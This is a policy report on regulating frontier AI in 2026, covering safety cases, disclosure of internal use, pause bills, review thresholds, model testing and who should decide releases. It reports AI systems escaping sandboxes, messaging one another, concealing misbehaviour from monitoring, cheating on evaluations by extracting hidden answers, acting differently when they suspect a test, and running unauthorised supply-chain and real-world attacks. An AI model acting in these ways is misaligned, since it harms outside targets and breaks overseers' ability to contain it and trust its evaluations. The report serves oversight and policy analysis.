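A safety case for OpenAI's research models might have rested on three claims: the agents could not reach the internet, they could not communicate with one another, and staff would notice if either changed. The first entry on the message board, on 12 May, disproved the second claim, and an agent disproved the first by reaching the internet on 26 May. Under a strict rule, OpenAI should have halted the run after the message board entry until it had fixed the problem or found another reason to think the run safe.

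The EU code contains part of this idea, since signatories must update a Model Report when its safety case no longer holds, but the company decides whether that has happened. OpenAI reasoned similarly in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, but it did not have to persuade anyone outside the company before going ahead.

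The people who write a safety case usually want the project to continue, so an independent reviewer should look for the argument's weakest assumption. A reviewer might still have approved OpenAI's case, because the company had validated its sandbox and nobody knew about the flaws. A safety case is therefore most useful when it states which observations would prove it wrong and somebody keeps watching for them after the company files it.

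### What companies should disclose about internal use

Reports on internal use would let outsiders judge the risk before an incident. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories and consider what could go wrong with each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosure | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; benchmark scores; share of computing power spent on running internal models | Reveals strategy; may push competitors to speed up | Publish after a delay or in summary; send details confidentially |
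| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that experts review | Reveals working methods; invites criticism of weak supervision | Publish a general description; give details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of tests for misalignment | Shows attackers, or the models themselves, where the weaknesses are | Redact public versions; share the rest through secure channels |
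| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to worrying behaviour | Embarrasses the company; gives competitors an excuse for equally weak practices | Publish summaries; allow confidential reviews |

If companies cannot report everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and how it plans to respond, how internal models are more capable than public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews. They want a new report at least every 90 days and whenever internal use changes significantly. A company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its last report.

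Existing rules require less. Neither California nor New York specifies which facts a developer's summaries of internal-use risk must contain. The public sees the company's framework, which covers safeguards and governance in general and need not describe any particular internal model. The EU code is more specific about usage, because a Model Report must describe how a model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But a model that stays inside the company may never need a report. Regulators could use the four categories as a list of questions for the reports they already receive.

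A report can also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify one, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. SB 53 adds to this deterrent by prohibiting materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But its maximum penalty of $1 million is modest, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any large developer under the law. Managers who must publish what they find may also prefer not to look for problems. Reports therefore work best alongside evaluators who can inspect the systems directly.

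The proposal also does not clearly cover the circumstances of the 2026 incidents. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models as those that do important work, such as AI research or the evaluation of other models. OpenAI's research model was itself being tested, so a report on internal use might not have mentioned it. A disclosure rule should also cover models in training and testing, at least once they can use tools.

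### A pause on training

All these instruments allow development to continue, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop much of it. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Neither chamber has passed it.

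The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, though the head of the department would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence outright, defining it as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

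The best argument for a pause is that milder measures rely on abilities that developers and governments have not yet demonstrated. OpenAI did not contain its agents, its staff did not act on the warnings, and California's law did not require a report. A pause would give a regulator time to hire people and write standards before the next generation of models arrives. It would also be easier to enforce than a duty to monitor well, because an inspector would only have to check whether a large run was under way. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking for a slowdown, Mission Local reports.

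Critics warn that a pause would weaken American competitiveness, and it would not bind developers abroad. Wiener wants frontier companies to slow down but has not supported a full pause. He points out that anyone can already download and alter many open models, including foreign ones. The Trump administration opposes even mandatory licensing of new models.

The bill's design raises other problems. A ban on modifying covered systems could prevent a developer from correcting a fault. Much of OpenAI's response to the July attack, for example, was further training to make its models behave better. The pause would have no fixed end. A later Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, much as European governments kept genetically modified crops off the market for years by not deciding whether to approve them. Unless "deploy" includes internal use, a company that had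 already trained a powerful model could keep using it for its own research, out of public view.

A more limited law could pause one run at a time. It would specify which events must stop a run, such as an escape from a sandbox or unauthorised access to another company's systems, and require an outside reviewer to agree before work resumed. Safety research and repairs could continue under containment. The law would stop a run only after the first warning, so it would protect less than a general pause if the first serious failure were irreversible. It would still be more binding than companies' own promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause at certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment that KQED cites.

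## Choosing which systems to review and what evidence to require

An authority that reviewed every AI model before release would spend most of its time on harmless ones. It needs a rule for choosing which models to review before anyone has examined them closely. It must also decide what evidence would justify allowing or refusing a release, even though the best models of 2026 are exceeding what many tests can measure.

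### The thresholds in current laws and bills

Most legislators start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds duties for developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, also uses 10²⁶, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

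Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets out the bill's three levels of duty. Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report before or when releasing it. A large developer would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed the framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed outside body to continually assess whether its precautions were good enough.

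In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to apply safety reviews to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

| Law, bill or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
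| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations | None for the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | More duties above $500m in annual revenue |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Covers every developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Over three years: more duties above $50m in revenue with at least $1bn in AI spending; most duties above $5bn with at least $10bn |
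| Americans for Responsible Innovation (proposal) | Frontier model | $100m a year on training compute, or $500m a year in AI revenue |
| Anthropic (proposal) | Above 10²⁵ operations | Over $500m a year in AI revenue, or over $1bn a year on AI research |

The remaining option is to select models by what they can do, as President Trump's executive order of June 2026 does with a classified benchmark of cyber ability.

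### What each threshold would catch and miss

Training compute is a practical basis for choosing which systems to review. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so a law can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. An analysis cited by JD Supra projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold would still cover all of them, though many would presumably be ordinary products by then.

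The threshold would also miss dangerous models that need less training. A specialised biology model could fall far below 10²⁶ operations and might not count as general-purpose. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, covered models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber tasks, but only those above 10²⁶ operations. Training compute also excludes the computing power people use to run a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in a summary of its work that raising the limit on this power changes which tasks an AI agent can solve.

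Any fixed threshold will need changing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them. Yet it would also direct the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach a given ability with less compute. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a broader or narrower definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it.

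A fixed training-cost threshold becomes more lenient over time. As chips and methods improve, $100 million buys a more capable model, so more dangerous models can fall below the threshold. The threshold also covers models that were expensive to train but turned out weak, and it encourages companies to disguise their spending. The FRONTIER Act addresses the disguised spending by counting AI spending regardless of how a company records it.

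Revenue is a good measure of which developers can afford to comply, but it measures danger poorly. Under California's test, a retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one mediocre model above the compute threshold would have the heavier duties, while a rich laboratory with no product would not. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, predicts that the bill's spending test will catch laboratories like Ilya Sutskever's SSI, which the commentary values at $32 billion. However, the bill also requires more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that sold nothing might stay out of the upper levels unless interest on its investors' money counted as revenue.

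The highest level of the FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a model as capable as OpenAI's best would not need to have a licensed body assess its risk. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Franklin defends the focus on a handful of companies because it spares start-ups unnecessary red tape. This is a good reason to exempt small companies from paperwork, but it doesn't justify letting a dangerous model go unexamined.

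Measured capability comes closest to what the authority cares about, because a rule based on it would cover a small dangerous model and exempt a large harmless one. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, so a developer could avoid the law by not testing. Such a rule can also cover tools that defenders need. A benchmark limited to cyberattacks would miss a model that was dangerous only in biology.

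The ability level that triggers a review also needs to be absolute, not relative to the current leading models. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Abilities that justify a review in January still justify one when an open-weight model reaches them in the summer.

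The best rule would probably combine compute and capability. Developers above a compute threshold would notify the authority and run a short standard test, and only models that reached a published level of ability would get a full review. The authority would also need the power to examine a model below the compute threshold if there was evidence of danger. Publishing the weights should trigger a new review. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by listing the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, which can require another transparency report.

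### Testing the model, its safeguards and the company

A reviewer has three things to examine: the model, the safeguards that stop customers from misusing it, and the company's controls. Examining the model means finding out what it can do and what it tends to do without being asked. The company's controls are its security, its monitoring and its ability to respond when something goes wrong. Excellent safeguards against misuse don't guarantee that the model is safe or that the company will notice a break-in.

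AISI switches off the filters that public versions of a model normally have, so that it can measure the model's underlying abilities and therefore what a thief could do with it.

AISI tested two OpenAI models in this way on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. It spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

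These results show that the models can break into a hardened network of this kind without human help, but not that they could break into any well-defended company. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one Windows defence for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

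Tests of ability are better at establishing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI also found that the model's performance in its simulated networks was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a higher limit might have turned some failures into successes.

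Capability tests can show useful differences between models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, against 14% and 17% for Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any challenge in the most difficult class. A reviewer could conclude from these results that safeguards designed for Sol might not be enough for Astra, without deciding exactly how dangerous Astra was.

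Safeguards need their own tests, in which experts try to get forbidden help from the version of the system that customers will use. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described vulnerabilities in every system AISI had tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to defeat the safeguards rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. These tests estimate how much effort an attacker needs, which is useful for a hosted service but almost worthless for an open-weight release.

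Confusing the model with its safeguards makes public debate harder to follow. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protection. If that protection works, it addresses the worry about what an ordinary customer could do with the model, but not the worry about stolen weights.

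The company's controls are the hardest to examine from outside. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and learned from OpenAI that the model had sometimes concealed misbehaviour during internal use. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and the company had disclosed it. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot show whether this has happened, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

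The bills in Congress would require different evidence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This evidence would suit an examination of the model's cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors would focus more on the company, including its governance and monitoring, and could ask for unredacted records at any time.

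A full review needs both kinds of evidence. The reviewer should receive the finished model with and without its filters, the model's written reasoning, the company's test results including failures, and records of incidents during internal use. The reviewer should also be allowed to attack the safeguards and the monitoring. METR received much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

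### Models that cheat or recognise a test

METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It estimates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

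| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. If a law required a review for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, the choice of scoring method would decide whether the law covered GPT-5.6 Sol. Each method has an argument for it, because a model that cheats has not shown it can do the task, but finding a way to cheat may itself take a dangerous skill. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A judgment that looked independent therefore rested partly on the company's own evidence.

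All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI examined sometimes cheated by breaking the rules of its cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. Asking the models about it did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either.

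AISI has people read the records of its tests before it publishes a result on capability. This takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to work quickly could make careful checking difficult. A legal deadline for reviews would create that pressure.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used a simulation to test whether the model, with its cyber filters off, would attack targets outside its instructions. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it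 sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed attacks after AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions.

AISI considers Astra's awareness of the simulation the main limitation of these results. Astra might have attacked because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. It might equally have restrained itself because it suspected that somebody was watching. Disguising the test better is difficult. In another AISI experiment, a sandboxed agent worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite measures to prevent this.

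OpenAI reached a more favourable view of the same model. According to its published safety report, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of OpenAI's coding tool. The two findings can both be true because OpenAI looked at everyday work, while AISI created a situation in which an attack would be useful and removed the filters that would have blocked it. A reviewer with only one of these results would get the comparison with Sol wrong for the other setting. This is a good reason to require tests in several settings, including some modelled on past incidents, which AISI found valuable. Even then, nobody can reliably anticipate kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

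Government testers can lose control of agents too. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI found that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. An authority that requires tests of dangerous models has to hold its evaluators to the same containment rules as developers.

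### How long a review can take

Under the executive order of June 2026, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The American AI Security Act would allow 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

One way to judge these periods is to compare them with how long a new model stays ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a capability index. Models that led the index stayed ahead for a median of 49 days.

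| Length of review | Share of the median lead |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 29% |
| 30 days | 61% |
| 60 days | 122% |
| 90 days | 184% |

A 30-day review would leave the typical leading model with 19 days at the top. With a 90-day review, the model would reach the public about six weeks after a rival had overtaken it. These figures assume that the developer could have released the model on the day the review began, and that its rivals did not have to wait. If every leading developer faced the same delay, their order might hardly change, although customers would get every model later. The figures matter most for competition with developers who are not subject to the law. They also overstate the loss, because a model can sell well without being the best in the world.

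When a review takes months, most of the time goes to building new tests and working out what unexpected results mean, not to running the tests. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, for example, lasted 42.6 hours, and a reviewer can run several copies at once. An authority could keep its reviews short by preparing tests in advance and receiving early versions of a model while the company is still working on it.

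### When a review is worth its cost

Whether a review is worthwhile depends on how often it catches a dangerous system, how much harm that prevents, and how much it costs to delay or wrongly block safe ones. For a review lasting D days, the benefit exceeds the cost if:

p·s·H > D·c + (1 − p)·f·L

The terms are:

- p, the chance that the system is dangerous
- s, the share of dangerous systems that the review catches
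- H, the harm that a dangerous system would cause
- c, the cost of each day's delay
- f, the share of safe systems that the review wrongly blocks
- L, the cost of wrongly blocking one

The left side is the harm the review can be expected to prevent. The right side consists of the cost of the delay, which every system incurs, and the expected cost of false alarms.

Nobody has measured these quantities for frontier models, so the following values are invented. Suppose p is 0.02, s is 0.6, H is $10 billion, c is $2 million, f is 0.05 and L is $500 million. The expected harm prevented is then 0.02 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $120 million. False alarms cost 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 million, or $24.5 million, and a 30-day delay costs another $60 million.

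| Review | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, catching 60% | $120m | $84.5m | Yes |
| 90 days, catching 60% | $120m | $204.5m | No |
| 30 days, catching 30% | $60m | $84.5m | No |

With these values, a review that catches 60% of dangerous systems is worthwhile if it takes no more than about 47 days. A 30-day review must catch at least about 43% to be worthwhile. A 90-day review would not be worthwhile even if it caught every dangerous system, because it could prevent at most $200 million in expected harm. But if the harm were $20 billion instead of $10 billion, a 90-day review would be worthwhile even if it caught only 60%.

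The quality of the tests therefore matters as much as their length. Cheating, small test budgets and models that can detect a test can all reduce s, and a reviewer who misreads the results can increase f. The table holds s constant, although a longer review might catch more. With the invented values, each extra ten days costs $20 million and must raise the catch rate by ten percentage points to justify that cost.

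The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. It compares a review with no review at all, but companies test their own models and sometimes hold them back, so s should include only the dangerous systems that they would otherwise have released. The formula also assumes that every dangerous system would cause the harm H if released, and that catching one prevents all of that harm. In practice, a company may fix the fault and release the model later, or thieves may steal the model during the wait.

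Delay can also help, because trusted partners who can use the model during the review may repair vulnerabilities before its release. Knowing that a review is coming may also make developers more careful, a benefit that isn't captured by counting the systems that reviews catch. But official approval of a dangerous model could make its users less careful.

The largest omission is irreversible harm. An average treats a small chance of an enormous disaster like a larger chance of a moderate loss, even if nobody could recover from the disaster. Delay and harm also affect different people, so a dollar total doesn't settle what is fair.

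The FRONTIER Act would require a similar judgment without setting numbers. A company would have to reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. Reviewers can't yet estimate these quantities well, so a short default review period is easier to defend than a long one. An extension would make sense when a reviewer can name the test it still needs to run and explain which result would change the decision.

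## Choosing who decides and what the public contributes

Once reviewers have tested a model, somebody has to decide whether the results justify stopping its release. American proposals from 2026 would leave that decision with the company or give it to a security agency, a federal judge or the Secretary of Commerce. None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

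### The company and its auditor

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised "robust internal controls" against unauthorised hacking and agreed to work with independent outside auditors, The Standard reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered.

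David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, argued that securities law and other existing powers would punish companies that failed to fix the problems their auditors found. But securities law mainly protects investors, so it would be easier to use against a company that hid a danger from its shareholders than against one that disclosed the danger and released the model anyway. Safety advocates also told Reuters that existing powers apply only after harm occurs. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, liked the idea of auditors but wanted them to report to an independent federal agency instead of to the companies' chief executives.

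Some states are turning parts of this arrangement into law. In September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Standard. Illinois's frontier safety law, SB 315, resembles California's SB 53. Singer and colleagues call the Californian approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own safeguards and public bodies check their claims. A Massachusetts proposal would make developers hire an independent evaluator every four months. Anthropic supported it in September, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

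An auditor is useful only if it is free to report findings that the company it audits dislikes. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan and others. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, neither a large developer nor its annual auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, though the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

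This audit only checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The licensed evaluator that a very large developer must hire would judge the precautions themselves, including those for internal use. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time so that the company could not withhold bad findings. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the evaluator would have another week to say whether the plan was adequate.

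The evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the company had failed to fix it. This encourages evaluators to report weaknesses, but they might list every conceivable one and bury the important ones. The bill also makes evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade cautious firms to take on the work, but victims could not sue an evaluator that was merely careless.

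The company would still choose its evaluator, but Anthropic suggests ways to discourage it from picking a lenient one. An agency could rate evaluators by the rigour of their published reasoning and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay evaluators, and they could have to wait before taking jobs with developers. Random assignment would probably help most, because an evaluator could no longer win a client by being lenient. Disclosing conflicts of interest would help less if the evaluator still needed the same company to rehire it the next year.

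There may also be too few evaluators to choose from. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology concludes that most of the institutions the plan relies on do not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by giving the largest developers a year to hire an evaluator after Commerce licenses the first one able to take on work. Congress's auditors would report annually on whether the market for evaluators was large and independent enough. Meanwhile, evaluators depend on invitations from developers, such as the employee-like access that Anthropic is giving to a team from METR.

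### A security agency

The American AI Security Act, which the House has sent to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, would come closest to requiring government approval for release. The Commerce Department would write the rules, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would examine each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. According to MeriTalk, a company could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

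Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A tester who knows which weapons a hostile state is trying to build can ask better questions about a model. But the NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so. The agency might be tempted to delay such a model's release for longer than safety required, or to keep the flaws secret.

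Secrecy would make such a conflict hard to detect. MeriTalk's account of the bill does not mention published reasons or an appeal. As described, the review would also not specifically cover a model that escapes its developer's control, which is how the July attack on Hugging Face began.

As under OpenAI's blueprint, the company could release the model if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension. Officials who did not want to defend a controversial release could let the deadline pass. Requiring the agency to publish a statement whenever it missed a deadline would make this harder.

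The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by contrast, would make release depend on the developer's cooperation rather than on the test results. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, but a developer that supplied everything required could apparently release a model even if its test results were alarming.

### A federal judge

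Anthropic has drafted a bill that would leave the decision to a court. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing the draft to members of Congress, which Anthropic confirmed. As Politico described the bill, the government could block the release or use of a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

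According to CNA, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome.

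A judge isn't selling a product or running for election, and both sides can test the evidence in court. Judges are not AI experts, but they regularly decide technical disputes with help from expert witnesses, and they can issue emergency orders quickly. The draft would also bar every other federal department and official from suspending a model. Anthropic had a particular reason to want this, because export controls had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

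The reported standard is high. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, a project that might take a year, experts could agree that the danger was serious while a judge doubted that it was imminent. One option in Anthropic's June framework was less restrictive and would have let an agency act when a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The framework also covered automated AI research that could worsen the other dangers, which is not on Politico's list.

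Both versions limit what officials can do on their own judgment. One of the framework's suggested safeguards would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it respond only to specified failures, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator without enough time or access. That would protect developers from a hostile administration, but the public would depend heavily on an evaluator that the developer may be paying.

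To stop a dangerous launch, Commerce would also need to know about the danger beforehand. The evaluations would reportedly be periodic, so a company could release a model between them. Anthropic's spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter" dangerous deployments, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

### The Secretary of Commerce

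The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for harm but gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending catastrophic risk. That wording doesn't require the deaths to be close, so a Secretary could argue that a model able to guide a year-long weapons project already presents the risk, though a court might disagree.

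Before issuing an order, the Secretary would usually notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. The order would be provisional and take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, which would leave the Secretary five days to replace it with a final order. A final order would last 90 days, until about day 135, and could be renewed only on new findings.

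At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, which is a lighter burden than proving that a catastrophe is likely. The Secretary could also appoint the hearing officer. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional one only by claiming that the law was unconstitutional. The developer could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a court considered the evidence, almost all of the 49 days that a leading model typically stays ahead of its rivals.

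The bill's protection for the public is also weak because it does not require developers to warn Commerce before releasing a model. A developer could publish its transparency report on the day of release. For the largest developers, an evaluator with continuing access might alert officials earlier. For others, officials could learn of a model's abilities at the same time as everyone else. An emergency order could then stop a hosted service, but it could not bring back published weights.

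The evaluator and the Secretary would also apply different standards. An evaluator that thought a model's catastrophic risk outweighed its benefits would recommend corrections, but the Secretary could suspend the model only if the risk was imminent. A company might therefore keep selling a model that its own evaluator considered inadequately protected. Commerce could narrow this gap through regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill does not specify their content.

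The choice of the Commerce Department is also open to question. One of its jobs is to promote American business, and its Secretary would appoint the officer who runs the scheme, a new Under Secretary for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for giving the Under Secretary a long list of duties but no budget beyond fees to fund a register of developers.

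Commerce is also in a political dispute. In November 2026 lawmakers criticised the department's handling of restricted chip sales to China, and House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Secretary's family had influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure in the main case at issue. An inquiry does not prove wrongdoing, but a company that received an emergency order in these circumstances would have an obvious reason to suspect favouritism.

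The bill has advanced little since July, when the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, he, Trahan and eight other members wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

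On 19 November Trahan published a new section-by-section summary that changed the bill's effect on the states. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised plan would override only weaker state laws, creating "a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the plan would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

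No bill text had followed by 26 November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The emergency powers described here therefore come from the July text and may change. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which makes a stricter version more likely. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

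### The proposals side by side

| | White House accord | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company | NSA, under Commerce rules | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Secretary of Commerce |
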